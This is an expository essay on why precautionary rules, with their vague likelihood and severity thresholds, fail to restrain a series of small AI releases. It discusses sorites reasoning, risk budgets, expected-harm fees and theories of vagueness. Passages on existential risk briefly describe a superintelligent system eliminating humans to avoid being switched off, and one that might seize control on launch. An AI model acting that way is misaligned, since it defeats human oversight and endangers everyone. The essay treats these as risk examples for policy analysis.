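# Why no single step in developing AI seems to cross a precautionary threshold

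## What a precautionary threshold is and how small steps seem to escape it

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for holding back from an activity, or taking protective measures, once its possible harm is grave and likely enough, even if science has not yet settled whether the harm will occur. Much of the principle's appeal comes from past cases in which authorities waited too long. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos, whose danger decision-makers disregarded because they lacked proof that it caused lung disease. When the proof arrived, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

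In 1987 the countries around the North Sea, worried about their fisheries, adopted a version of the precautionary principle to guide how they regulated pollutants. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, count this as the principle's first major appearance in an international treaty. The principle has since entered European environmental law, health policy and the regulation of new technologies.

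Artificial intelligence (AI) seems an obvious candidate for the same treatment, because some researchers believe that advanced systems could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. But many developers release many systems, often only somewhat more capable than earlier ones, and each release may add only slightly to the risk. A rule that applies only to large risks may therefore apply to none of these releases, even though their combined risk is large enough to call for caution.

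### The Rio Declaration and a stricter wording

The best-known formulation of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It says that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, governments may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to put off cost-effective measures. This demands rather little. Turner and Hartzell point out that anyone who takes no precautions complies fully if they give some reason other than uncertainty.

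*On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson, 2018) compares the Rio text with a stricter version written in 2010 by the risk researcher Terje Aven. Aven's version requires people to take precautions or give up an activity if it could have serious consequences that are scientifically uncertain. Unlike the Rio text, which only rules out uncertainty as an excuse for delay, Aven's version requires caution and does not limit it to cost-effective measures.

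The two differ, but they share a structure that the philosopher Neil Manson found in all formulations of the principle. Each has a damage condition (how bad the possible harm must be), a knowledge condition (how good the evidence must be) and a remedy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the economist Alan Randall's general form: given evidence stronger than E of a threat more serious than T, respond with a remedy more potent than R. The remedy may be a ban, or it may be a step that makes the harm less likely, limits it, or prepares for its repair. A rule that "restrains" an AI release may therefore require the developer either to add safeguards or to keep the system back.

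### Why the rule needs a threshold

The Rio text and Aven's both set thresholds for severity and likelihood, though neither gives a number. The word "serious" sets the threshold for severity. The words "threats" and "could" set a less obvious one for likelihood, because someone has to decide how likely a harm must be before it counts as a threat. Turner and Hartzell observe that, on the weakest reading, every risky activity raises a threat of harm, so a gardener using a little weed killer falls under the same rule as large-scale agricultural spraying.

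A rule that sets no minimum likelihood of catastrophe also undermines itself. Manson discusses a version on which the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to call for a remedy, and objects that the remedy might also lead to catastrophe. A ban on a technology, for example, could have terrible effects that nobody foresees, so the rule would count against the ban as well as the technology.

Stefánsson gives another reason for a threshold. Most defenders of the principle, like most people, accept some trade-offs between catastrophic risk and ordinary benefits. Most people know about the warnings concerning AI, for example, but still endorse AI research for the sake of safer roads and better medical diagnoses. To allow such trade-offs, the principle can set a level below which catastrophic risk is acceptable, or it can count one option as worse than another only if it makes the catastrophe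 *sufficiently* more likely. Without either clause, even a tiny increase in catastrophic risk could outweigh any benefit. A risk small enough to ignore is often called a de minimis risk.

A precautionary threshold is the level of likelihood and severity at which a precautionary rule starts to apply. The likelihood does not have to be a percentage. The philosopher Daniel Steel imagines a decision-maker who can only sort possible outcomes into those with strong, moderate or minimal evidence and those that are merely possible, and a threshold can be set even on that rough scale. If the rule requires a great deal of evidence before it applies, it fails in the uncertain cases people wanted it for, a difficulty that Turner and Hartzell call the threshold problem. Aven (2023), in *A risk and safety science perspective on the precautionary principle*, concludes that the principle is relevant only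 when the uncertainties and risks are "considerable and scientific", which leaves open what counts as considerable.

The main alternative to rules of this kind uses expected value, which is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A release with a 99.9 per cent chance of a benefit worth 10 and a 0.1 per cent chance of a loss worth 1,000 has an expected value of 9.99 minus 1, or 8.99.

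*Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2025) describes expected utility theory as the dominant view of how one ought to decide. The theory recommends the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility, where utility measures how good an outcome is. It needs no threshold, because a tiny probability simply gets a tiny weight. However, the probabilities it relies on may be missing. One of Stewart's examples is whether slowing AI research would help to prevent human extinction or would delay great improvements in the lives of millions.

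### The argument in numbered steps

The argument that small steps escape the rule goes back to a worry about accumulating risk. In *Time for caution*, Thoma (2022) raised this worry for precautionary principles in general, and the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh applied it to AI in a commentary in the journal *Philosophy of AI*.

1. A precautionary rule restrains a choice only if the risk in question lies above the threshold of likelihood and severity.
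2. Each release of a slightly stronger AI system adds very little risk.
3. The threshold is vague, and no single addition takes the total over it.
4. So the rule never restrains any release.
5. Yet the whole series of releases is one that the rule should restrain.

The first three lines are premises, the fourth is meant to follow from them, and the fifth is the reason the result is unwelcome. The additions in premise 2 may be slight increases in the probability of a catastrophe with each stronger system, or increases in the harm a failure would do as more AI systems work inside connected parts of the economy, politics and the military.

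Some invented figures show why the argument needs premise 3 as well as premise 2. Suppose that each release carries an independent 0.02 per cent chance of catastrophe, and that the rule applies from 1 per cent upwards. No single release comes near the threshold. But the chance that at least one of *n* releases ends in catastrophe is 1 − 0.9998ⁿ, or about 0.995 per cent for 50 releases, 1.015 per cent for 51 and almost 4 per cent for 200. If the threshold were exactly 1 per cent, release number 51 would take the total over it, and anyone keeping count could stop there.

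Premise 3 denies that there is any such release. Actual precautionary rules speak of "serious" threats, not of 1 per cent, and nobody can name the release at which a risk that was not yet serious became so. (Philosophers know this pattern as the sorites argument, after the Greek word for a heap: one grain never makes the difference between a heap and no heap.)

The same problem arises outside AI. Stefánsson shows that a rule with a fixed threshold can approve each chemical in a set individually and still reject using them all, even when the chemicals do not interact.

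### What "threshold" can refer to

So far "threshold" has meant the level at which a rule calls for action. People also use it for a point in the world and for a line in a law or policy.

The danger point is the amount of an activity at which a catastrophe in fact becomes unavoidable or much more likely. Vredenburgh takes an example from banking. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. For a long time the system still withstood shocks, because a bank that ran short could borrow from another. Below a certain level of reserves, the system could no longer withstand them, and that level did not depend on what regulators believed. A sensible rule therefore sets its threshold for action some way before the danger point. There may be little warning as the danger point gets closer. Other banks could absorb the early bank failures, so those failures gave nobody a reason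 to tighten the rules.

Other lines are drawn by convention. To set an acceptable human dose of a chemical, toxicologists take an exposure that proved acceptable in animal experiments and divide it by a safety factor, usually 100. Nothing in particular happens to the body at that dose. The factor allows for what toxicologists do not know about how animal results apply to people.

AI developers set their own thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie stronger safeguards to stated levels of model capability. These thresholds are conventions, so even an exact one can still be in the wrong place. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), some developers use these levels to trigger a decision not to release a model or to stop development, while others tighten security at each successive level. Translating a capability level into the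 likelihood and severity of harm takes further work. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) attempts this for cyberattacks by restating company thresholds as additional expected harm per year, using its own illustrative estimates as inputs.

A vague threshold, which has borderline cases and no evident exact boundary, is also different from a threshold that nobody has found. "Likely enough" is vague in this way. Further research on AI would not reveal the probability at which something becomes likely enough, though people could agree on one.

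An unknown threshold has an exact location that the decision-maker does not know, like the load at which a particular bridge gives way. Research can help locate it, though not always in time. *Precaution, Information and Time Inconsistency on the Value of the Precautionary Principle*, a discussion paper in economics, models a decision-maker who may pass a tipping point and not find out. Vague and unknown thresholds often occur together, as when a vague rule is meant to keep people away from a danger point whose position they do not know.

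Some harm has no threshold of either sort and grows with the activity. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a possible case in everyday conversations with chatbots. Each reply to a distressed user may acknowledge the distress, offer a plausible interpretation and contain nothing prohibited, while the replies together gradually shape what the user believes and does. There may be no single reply at which the conversations became harmful, so a regulator who wants to draw a line has to do so by convention.

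### Where the argument can come under pressure

Someone could reject premise 1 and do without a threshold, either by using expected value or by adopting a lexical rule. A lexical rule gives avoiding catastrophe absolute priority over every ordinary benefit, so even the smallest added risk counts against a release. Stefánsson finds such absolutism too implausible to discuss at length, and many defenders of precaution reject it.

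Premise 2, that each release adds very little, is harder to defend when no one knows where the danger point is. If there is a sharp danger point ahead, a small step in capability could be a large step in danger, because one of the releases will pass that point. A release that seems to add a little harm then carries a small chance of causing the whole harm. When there are several developers, a company may also say that its release adds nothing, since a competitor would have put out a similar system within months. This is the usual difficulty with collective harm, which many acts produce together although no single act seems to make it worse.

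The vagueness of the threshold matters only to premise 3. If vague words have exact boundaries, or if a regulator replaces those words with a number, then some release takes the total over the threshold.

The step to line 4 depends on the scope of the choice, meaning whether the rule is applied to a single release, a series over time or the releases of many developers together. In the invented example, the running total has passed 2 per cent by release 120. Earlier releases took it over the 1 per cent threshold, but a rule applied to the total would still restrain release 120. The release escapes only if one counts just the risk it adds, or treats the risks of earlier releases as over. This way of judging fits a rule that ignores small differences in risk better than it fits a rule with a fixed level.

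Line 5 raises the question of who chooses the series. A single developer could in principle foresee where a run of individually attractive releases leads and make a plan, but it would then have to keep to the plan each time the next release looked worthwhile. With many developers, no one faces the choice between the whole series and something safer, and it is not obvious to whom the rule applies. Turner and Hartzell met this difficulty with genetically modified food. They could not settle whether shoppers who buy it, or officials who fail to regulate it, contribute to the risky activity and so should take precautions themselves.

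## Judging one release or the whole series

Precautionary principles appeal to many people as a protection against procrastination, especially over risks that are hard to quantify. Thoma argues that they protect against it less than they seem to.

Thoma argues that a risk grave and likely enough to trigger a precautionary rule has typically built up over time, so a rule applied to one act at a time will seldom restrain anything. She concludes that precautionary principles give the verdicts their defenders want only if they are diachronic, meaning that they govern an agent's choices over a stretch of time. The usual wordings would need some added structure to do this. The Rio Declaration, for instance, refers to threats of serious damage without specifying whether the threat comes from one factory's discharge this year or from a century of discharges.

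In Thoma's view, adding this structure does not fully solve the problem, because diachronic principles, which apply to the whole series, can also encourage delay. Their thresholds are vague, so an agent can always take one more step without clearly crossing one. Agents also tend to ignore bygone risks, meaning risks they have already run without harm, and agents who do so often violate a diachronic principle.

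### Which releases belong together

Vredenburgh makes the same point about artificial intelligence. A single new system that would improve medical care or help manage a scarce resource would add very little risk and create significant value, so she expects the precautionary principle to require its release. But if a decision-maker considers all decisions to develop and deploy advanced AI together, the principle would probably recommend caution. The principle does not determine which of these scopes to use.

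"Require" is perhaps too strong. Below its threshold, a precautionary rule has no verdict to give, and it is ordinary weighing of costs and benefits that favours the release. The conflict between the scopes remains either way. Vredenburgh adds that the decision-maker cannot escape it by looking for an option that both scopes support, because there isn't one. She expects cultural and other factors to settle how far ahead politicians look, and their record on climate change makes her pessimistic. (She thinks an accident more likely than reflection to prompt a ban.)

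A good argument against judging each release alone is that the result can depend on how a company divides up an improvement. A company can often ship the same improvement as one large release or as a dozen small updates. The large release might exceed the threshold when no single update would, even though the danger to everyone else is the same.

But a wide scope has no obvious limit. It could cover one company's systems, all AI systems, or every technology that might cause a catastrophe, over ten years or forever. An activity with a constant 0.001 per cent chance of catastrophe each year has a cumulative chance of 1 per cent after about 1,005 years, so a rule that added up risks with no time limit would eventually forbid almost anything. Anyone who applies the rule to a series therefore has to justify their choice of series, and the rule's wording gives little guidance on how to choose.

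### When the count starts again

Suppose each release carries an independent 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe, and the rule applies at 1 per cent or more. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 0.996 per cent over ten releases, which is just under the threshold. It rises to 1.09 per cent over eleven releases and 9.5 per cent over a hundred.

Suppose ten releases have gone well and the developer is considering the eleventh. The chance that this release will cause a catastrophe is still 0.1 per cent. The figure of 1.09 per cent was the combined risk of all eleven releases before the first one, and most of that risk has since passed without harm. A developer who restarts the count after each safe release makes no mistake in arithmetic, but the rule then never applies, and the developer can make all hundred releases.

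Applying the rule to all the planned releases together does not solve the problem, because the developer can add one release to the plan after each success without breaking the rule. At the outset, the rule forbids a plan of eleven releases but permits a plan of ten, which carries a risk of 0.996 per cent. Once the first release has gone safely, a plan for ten more carries the same risk, so the rule permits that too.

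Someone who wants the series to end at ten releases must therefore count risks that have already passed. The argument for counting them is that the limit was worth having only if it capped the total risk, which a limit that resets cannot do. The argument against is that refusing the eleventh release prevents exactly as much risk as refusing the first would have, so if the benefits justified the first, equal benefits seem to justify the eleventh.

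A safe record can still matter as evidence. The example assumes that everyone knows the chance is 0.1 per cent. Suppose instead that a regulator thinks each release is equally likely to carry a 0.1 per cent chance or a 1 per cent chance, with the same figure applying to every release. After a hundred safe releases, the regulator should lower the probability of the higher figure from 50 to about 29 per cent, and the estimated risk of the next release falls from 0.55 to about 0.36 per cent. This inference holds only if the next release resembles the earlier ones, so a record built on weaker systems is poor evidence about a much stronger one.

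### Risks that remain open

A release may also create a continuing risk, because people go on using the system. If each system in the example instead carries a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe for every year it remains in use, ten systems together carry a 0.996 per cent chance over the coming year, and an eleventh raises it to 1.09 per cent. This total includes no past risks, since the first ten systems will still be dangerous during that year, so restarting the count with the eleventh would plainly be wrong. The developer could, however, keep the total from rising by withdrawing an old system, which would not help if the earlier risks were already over.

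| What the decision-maker counts after ten safe releases | Chance of catastrophe | Does a 1 per cent rule apply? |
|---|---|---|
| The eleventh release alone | 0.1% | No |
| The next ten releases | 0.996% | No |
| All eleven releases, as seen from the start | 1.09% | Yes |
| The coming year, with eleven systems in use at 0.1% a year each | 1.09% | Yes |

Whether AI risks stay open depends partly on how a catastrophe would come about. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes. Under the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The standard example is a system far more intelligent than people that pursues a harmless-sounding goal, such as making paperclips, and eliminates humans because they might switch it off.

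The accumulative hypothesis is that a series of smaller disruptions weakens society until some triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. In Kasirzadeh's account, a local disturbance spreads through the links between economic, political and military systems. Other failures amplify it, sometimes in feedback loops, until the whole network passes a critical point and changes abruptly. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which seem minor individually but together change the climate.

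Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040. Faked material has made rational public debate nearly impossible, attackers use networks of household devices to attack power grids, and automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Societies might recover from any one of these. Kasirzadeh describes a possible route to catastrophe without estimating its probability, and leaves the question of where the critical points lie to other work.

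In Vredenburgh's example of the banks and their shrinking reserves, risk accumulates in this way, since no single powerful bank creates a financial crisis. Central banks now run stress tests to estimate how well banks could withstand a sudden change in financial conditions. Vredenburgh wants researchers to develop similar ways to measure how vulnerable social systems are to AI.

She also points out that a halt in technical progress would not end accumulative risk. Organisations could keep installing existing systems in more places, so a regulator who counted only new releases would miss part of the growth in risk.

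The problem of scope arises on the decisive route as well as the accumulative one, since small steps can also raise the probability of a sudden catastrophe. The two routes differ more sharply over risks already taken. If a system might have seized control on launch but did not, and the developer then withdraws it, that danger is over. On the accumulative route, damage to trust or institutions lasts after the system that caused it is gone.

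The percentages also fit the accumulative route less well, because they are calculated as if the risks were independent. When disruptions amplify one another, the eleventh system may add far more danger than the first, even if the two are identical.

### The cost of ignoring small risks

The obvious reply is to judge releases together and still disregard risks that really are small. Two formal results from Stefánsson show the drawbacks of doing so. Both grew out of a theorem in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006), in which Peterson argued that no version of the principle can reasonably guide decisions that might have fatal outcomes. The first result strengthens Peterson's theorem, and the second applies to a different version of the principle.

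The first result concerns the rule that an option is objectionable only if it makes catastrophe *sufficiently* more likely than another option does. The rule applies only when the two catastrophes are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely. Stefánsson combines it with two conditions. One is that a better chance of an ordinary good can at least make up for some increase in the chance of catastrophe. The other is transitivity, which requires that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.

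No decision rule can satisfy all of these, and a series of releases shows why. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 2 per cent before any release, each release raises it by 0.1 percentage points, and a difference of one percentage point counts as sufficient.

1. Each release adds too little risk for the rule to object, and it brings benefits large enough to make up for that risk. So one release is at least as good as none, two are at least as good as one, and so on up to ten.
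2. By transitivity, ten releases are at least as good as none.
3. Ten releases put the chance of catastrophe at 3 per cent, a full point above where it began. The rule therefore ranks no releases above ten.

Lines 2 and 3 contradict each other, so a defender of the rule has to reject the trade-offs, reject transitivity, or stop ignoring small differences.

The theorem covers only choices in which each option has one possible catastrophic outcome. The decision-maker does not need numerical probabilities, but at least some comparisons of likelihood must make sense, so the theorem does not apply under complete ignorance. It must also be possible to raise the chance of catastrophe far enough for the difference to count as sufficient. If each release added half as much risk as the one before, starting at 0.1 points, the total added risk would never exceed 0.2 points and the example would produce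 no contradiction.

Most of the dispute has been about the trade-offs. Peterson's original theorem assumed that ordinary benefits could exactly offset some increase in catastrophic risk. Steel objected that a decision-maker with only rough grades of evidence cannot find an exact balance without drawing arbitrary lines. Boyer (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle really incoherent?*, argued that catastrophic and ordinary outcomes may be incommensurable, meaning roughly that no common scale measures both.

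Stefánsson's version requires only that the benefits at least make up for the risk, which avoids Steel's objection and, on the usual understanding of incommensurability, Boyer's too. Freedom and pleasure may have no exact rate of exchange, but a life with a great deal of pleasure and slightly less freedom can still be at least as good as a life with little of either. Stewart shows that impossibilities remain even when the theory starts from what people would choose and doesn't assume that they can rank every pair of outcomes. Someone who rejects all trade-offs avoids these results but must accept a lexical rule.

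The rule in the second result ignores any risk below a fixed level. It can satisfy transitivity, but it conflicts with a condition that Stefánsson calls sub-alternative dominance. Under this condition, if every part of one option is at least as good as the matching part of another, the first option as a whole should be at least as good as the second. For example, someone who prefers living in Boston to living in Miami in each of the four seasons should prefer living in Boston year-round.

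The condition fails when the parts affect one another. A person might reasonably prefer a few drinks to none on any given evening, yet prefer never drinking to drinking every night. Stefánsson therefore limits the condition to cases where combining the parts doesn't change how likely or desirable the outcomes are relative to one another.

The conflict arises even then. Suppose a rule ignores any chance of catastrophe below 1 per cent, and two independent releases each carry a 0.6 per cent chance. Each release is then judged on its benefits alone and looks worthwhile. Together they carry a chance of about 1.2 per cent, so under the rule, making neither is better than making both. As before, the theorem assumes that some trade-offs are acceptable (here, when the risk is not already exactly at the threshold) and that the risk can rise far enough to cross the threshold. The threshold also has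 to stay roughly fixed. Moving it to suit each case could avoid the result, but Stefánsson doubts that such a rule would guide anyone.

This result is less damaging than the first. A person who breaks transitivity has inconsistent preferences, whereas a person who breaks sub-alternative dominance only loses the ability to divide a large decision into small ones. Stefánsson considers this a serious practical problem. A planner deciding which chemicals farmers may use would have to consider every chemical for which anyone might ever apply, instead of judging applications as they came in. An AI regulator would have to assess systems that nobody has designed yet. If the accumulative hypothesis is right, AI systems affect one another, so the theorem no longer applies. But the case for judging them one at a time is then even weaker.

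Steel, who defends the precautionary principle, reads the results as a list of conditions that its defenders must give up. That seems a reasonable answer for the rule with a fixed level. The regulator gives up judging each release in isolation and looks for a workable way to judge them together.

### A risk budget

One way to judge the whole series is to set a risk budget, which fixes the total risk allowed across all releases. Each release uses up part of it. With a budget of 1 per cent and releases that each carry a risk of 0.1 per cent, the developer may make ten and must then stop. The regulator needs to know only how much of the budget earlier releases have used, not what later ones will look like.

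In economics, *Precaution, Information and Time Inconsistency on the Value of the Precautionary Principle*, by Louise Guillouet and David Martimort, defines the precautionary principle as capping actions at a level nobody can change for a fixed period. A developer who could raise the cap whenever the next release looked worthwhile would in effect be judging each release on its own.

For AI, the formal proposals so far work on a smaller scale. *CENTRY* (2026), a method for monitoring an AI system's risk over time, sets separate maximum risks for the system's data, hardware and models, and adds them to get a total budget. The system is acceptable only if its estimated risk, which is updated as new evidence comes in, stays within that budget. Because the budget covers only one system, a budget for many releases would need someone to set it, a way to share it, and an agreed way to measure how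 much of it each release uses.

The total risk depends on who sets the budget. If five developers each adopt a budget of 1 per cent and use all of it, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 4.9 per cent, even though each has kept to its own limit. A single budget for all five would need an authority that can bind them all, and that authority would also have to decide how long the budget lasts. If it allowed a fresh 1 per cent every year, the total risk over fifty years could reach 39.5 per cent.

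Sharing one budget also raises problems. Equal shares of a 1 per cent budget would give each of the five developers two releases at 0.1 per cent each. If developers draw on the budget in order of arrival, each has a reason to release early, before its rivals use up the rest. Minor products may then exhaust the budget and block a later system that would have done far more good. Developers could trade their allowances, as firms trade permits to emit carbon dioxide, but trading would tend to move the allowances towards the most profitable releases, which are not always those that do the most good.

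The hardest part of keeping a risk budget is measuring the risk. If a developer estimates the risk of each release at 0.1 per cent but the true figure is 0.3, ten releases that appear to fit the budget carry a total risk of almost 3 per cent. A developer that estimates its own risks can also make the budget last longer by choosing low estimates. The budget also has to combine quite different dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, into one figure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes this kind of overall judgement as underdeveloped for the most advanced AI systems, and says it is unclear whether a single unacceptable risk should make a whole system unacceptable.

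Even if risks are measured well, a risk budget needs a rule for whether to count risks that have passed. If it counts them, each release permanently uses up part of the budget. If it counts only the risks of systems still in use, developers can recover part of the budget by withdrawing a system. This gives them a reason to retire old systems, but it doesn't limit the total risk they run over the years.

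### Charging each release its expected harm

Another approach drops the threshold and weighs each release's expected harm against its benefits. A 0.1 per cent chance of losing 1,000 units is an expected harm of 1 unit, so the release should go ahead if its benefits are worth more than that. A regulator could make this comparison, or the developer could pay a fee equal to the expected harm. The developer would have to pay the fee in advance, since a bankrupt company could not pay damages and nobody could collect them after human extinction.

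Under this scheme, small steps no longer escape the charge, because no risk is too small to count. A developer pays the same for the eleventh release as for the first. Dividing one release into ten smaller ones leaves the total about the same, provided that the parts together carry the same risk as the whole. When risks amplify one another, however, the charge for a system depends on which others are already in use, and the developer of the last one may pay for a danger that all of them helped to create.

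Counting the risk of each release does not always produce caution. If each release in the example brings a benefit of 2, all hundred pass the test. The benefits total 200 and the expected harm about 95, because the catastrophe can happen only once. Society has then accepted a 9.5 per cent chance of catastrophe through a series of small steps, even though the risk of each was counted correctly. Someone who thinks expected value is the right guide will see nothing wrong with that, but most defenders of precaution will see it as the kind of result the principle was meant to prevent.

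In *Weighing the risks of climate change*, Buchak takes a position between the two. She argues that climate policy should give extra weight to the worse possible consequences but still some weight to the better ones. This approach often leads to recommendations like those of the precautionary principle, but it also takes account of the downsides of precaution. For example, if the extra weight doubled the harm counted against each release from 1 to 2, a release with a benefit of 1.5 would pass the ordinary test but fail the weighted one.

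Both methods need estimates of probability, which may be unavailable. Suppose experts can say only that the chance of catastrophe from a release is between 0.01 and 1 per cent. The ordinary charge is then between 0.1 and 10, so a benefit of 2 could be twenty times the charge or only a fifth of it. A budget has the same problem, because no one can tell how much of it a release has used. Charging does handle small errors better, because they change the charge only slightly, while a small error near a threshold can reverse the verdict on a release with huge benefits.

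### The costs of holding back

All of these methods could also leave out the dangers of restraint. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes this objection in *Precautions & nature*. He does not object to weak versions of the precautionary principle, such as the Rio Declaration's. Strong versions require people to avoid any step that creates a risk of harm. Sunstein argues, much as Manson does about bans, that regulation creates risks too, so the strong principle forbids the very measures it requires. He thinks the principle seems helpful only when people ignore some of the risks.

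A threshold resolves part of this objection. A rule that restrains only grave and likely harms can forbid a dangerous release without also forbidding the delay, as long as the delay carries no comparable risk. *Defending the Precautionary Principle Against Three Criticisms* (Ahteensuu, 2007) concludes that none of the charges of vagueness, incoherence and harmful effects is a reason to abandon the principle altogether.

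The harms of delay, though, can add up just as the risks of release can. Suppose that a safety review holds back each new medical system by a month, in which the system would have saved twenty lives. No single review would look like a disaster, but a hundred of them would result in 2,000 deaths. Decision-makers should therefore judge risks and delays over the same scope, whether that is one release or the whole series. A regulator who adds up the risks of all the releases but looks at each delay separately will underestimate the harm of caution, and a company that does the reverse will underestimate the danger of release.

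The 2,000 deaths are a terrible loss, but a rule about catastrophes may reasonably treat them differently from human extinction. The comparison becomes closer if AI also reduces other catastrophic risks. For example, if each release added a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe but, by speeding up vaccine research, removed a 0.05 per cent chance of an equally bad pandemic, the net addition would be about 0.05 per cent. The series would then reach the 1 per cent threshold at release 21 rather than release 11. If each release removed more catastrophic risk than it added, a rule that limited the total risk would favour going ahead.

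## Thresholds with no exact boundary

The risk budgets discussed so far have an exact limit, such as 1 per cent, so anyone who adds up the risk of every release can tell which one takes the total over it. A vague word such as "serious" in the Rio Declaration sets no exact limit, so a regulator who keeps the same total may never reach a point where the rule clearly applies.

### The sorites argument

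Eubulides of Miletus, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC, is traditionally credited with the puzzle of the heap. The puzzle can be applied to a series of AI releases that each add slightly to the danger. Let N(*n*) mean that the total danger after *n* releases is not yet great enough to justify stopping.

1. Base case: N(0). Before any release, the danger is not enough to call for a stop.
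2. Step premise: for every number *n*, if N(*n*), then N(*n* + 1). One more release never makes the difference.
3. Conclusion: N(1,000), and the same for any larger number.

The base case and the step premise give N(1). N(1) and the step premise give N(2), and a thousand such inferences lead to N(1,000). If a thousand releases would clearly be dangerous enough to stop, some part of the argument must be wrong.

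The base case is hard to deny, so most people suspect the step premise. But in standard logic, if not every step leaves the verdict unchanged, then some step changes it. There would then be an exact number of releases that is not dangerous enough to stop, while one more would be, yet vague terms like "dangerous enough" seem to have no such boundary.

The argument also works backwards. A thousand releases are clearly dangerous enough to stop. If withdrawing one system never makes the difference, then even zero releases are dangerous enough to stop. A developer who uses the forward argument to defend the next release has no obvious reason to reject the backward one, which would have blocked the first release. The two conclusions contradict each other, so a premise that sounds obvious at each step can't be trusted over a long series.

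### Four theories of vagueness

Suppose everyone agrees that 40 or fewer releases are not dangerous enough to stop and that 60 or more are. Totals from 41 to 59 are borderline cases.

The philosophers Timothy Williamson and Roy Sorensen defend epistemicism, the view that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can know. On this view, one release, perhaps release 47, crosses the threshold, so the step premise is false, although it fails only at that release. Williamson holds that the boundary depends on how people use the words and that changes in use too small to notice could move it, so someone who named the right release would only have made a lucky guess.

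This theory treats vagueness as a kind of uncertainty. Suppose a regulator thinks that one release from 41 to 60 crosses the line, and that each is equally likely to be the one. Each release then has a 5 per cent chance of crossing it, so the regulator can reasonably believe of each that it probably makes no difference. By release 50, however, there is a 50 per cent chance that the total has already crossed the line. Crossing it need not change anything in the world, since the line marks where a phrase stops applying and may be far from any point of danger.

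Supervaluationists point out that there are many acceptable ways to make a vague phrase precise. They count a statement as true if it is true under all of them, false if it is false under all of them, and otherwise neither. The example has twenty such ways, each putting the last acceptable total at a different number from 40 to 59. Each sets an exact boundary, so the step premise is false under all twenty and therefore false.

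For a borderline release, the claim "Release 51 makes no difference" is true on nineteen of the twenty ways of drawing the line and false on one, so it is neither true nor false. Critics find it odd to say that some release crosses the line when no particular release can truly be said to cross it.

Supervaluationism gives a decision-maker clear verdicts outside the borderline region and none inside it. For cases where several rankings of the options are acceptable, Stewart describes a rule that permits any option ranked first on at least one of them. A regulator could then stop anywhere in the borderline region but could not go on to a hundred releases. However, the rule can exclude compromises. If one ranking puts a wide release first, a limited release second and no release last, and another reverses that order, the limited release comes first on neither. Some decision theorists think such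 rules permit too much and add a test to choose among the permitted options. Stewart explores applying precaution and weighing trade-offs one after the other, because the two conflict when applied together.

Other philosophers allow truth to come in degrees. Suppose "not yet dangerous enough to stop" is completely true of 40 releases, and its degree of truth falls by 0.05 with each further release, reaching 0 at 60. It is then 0.5 true of 50 releases and 0.45 true of 51. On a common way of calculating, the statement "if 50 releases are not dangerous enough to stop, neither are 51" is true to degree 0.95, which is 1 minus the 0.05 drop. The general step premise is only as true as its least true instance, so it is also true to degree 0.95. Each inference can lose a little truth, and over twenty steps the losses add up until the conclusion is completely false.

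A regulator could match its response to the degree of truth, for example by requiring more testing at release 50 than at release 42. But it must either allow a release or block it, so it still has to choose a degree at which to stop. It is also hard to explain why the degree of truth should begin to drop after exactly 40 releases.

Contextualists hold that the boundary moves with the context. When someone compares two neighbouring totals, the totals look alike, so the person puts both on the same side of the boundary. The step between them therefore doesn't cross the boundary while someone is considering it, although some other step does in that context.

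The philosopher Diana Raffman adds that the verdict can depend on where the series began. A regulator who approves releases one at a time might not judge the total too dangerous until release 55, while one who starts with a hundred systems and considers withdrawing them one at a time might judge the total too dangerous until only 45 remain. A developer therefore benefits when each release is compared only with the one before, and a regulator can counter this by comparing the new total with a much earlier one.

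| Theory | "Release 51 makes no difference" | "No release makes a difference" |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | True or false, but nobody can know which | False |
| Supervaluationism | Neither true nor false | False |
| Degrees of truth | True to degree 0.95 | True to degree 0.95 |
| Contextualism | True when someone compares 50 with 51 | False in any single context |

The step premise is not completely true on any of these theories, so vagueness alone cannot show that a precautionary rule never applies. However, the theories do not specify the number at which a regulator should stop.

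### A rule with two utilities

Under a lexical rule, even the smallest added risk of catastrophe outweighs every ordinary benefit, so the rule needs no threshold of likelihood. The philosophers Paul Bartha, Tyler DesRoches and Daniel Steel developed a mathematical version of this rule. Stefánsson describes and criticises it in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* (2024).

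Their model gives each outcome two utilities. The first, *u*₁, is −1 if the outcome is a catastrophe and 0 if it is not. The second, *u*₂, measures ordinary costs and benefits. Each option A then has two expected utilities:

EU₁(A) = Σ *u*₁(A & *s*ᵢ) × *p*(*s*ᵢ | A)

EU₂(A) = Σ *u*₂(A & *s*ᵢ) × *p*(*s*ᵢ | A)

Here the *s*ᵢ are the possible states of the world, and *p*(*s*ᵢ | A) is the probability of a state if the decision-maker chooses A. Since *u*₁ is always −1 or 0, EU₁ is simply the probability of catastrophe with a minus sign in front. The rule chooses B over A in two cases:

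- EU₁(B) is greater than EU₁(A), which means that B is less likely to lead to catastrophe; or
- EU₁ is the same for both, and EU₂(B) is greater than EU₂(A).

Suppose a release carries a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe and an expected ordinary benefit of 1,000, while holding it back carries no chance of catastrophe and no benefit. EU₁ is −0.001 for the release and 0 for holding it back, so the rule requires holding it back. This would be true even if the benefit were a million, because ordinary benefits matter only when the options have equal EU₁.

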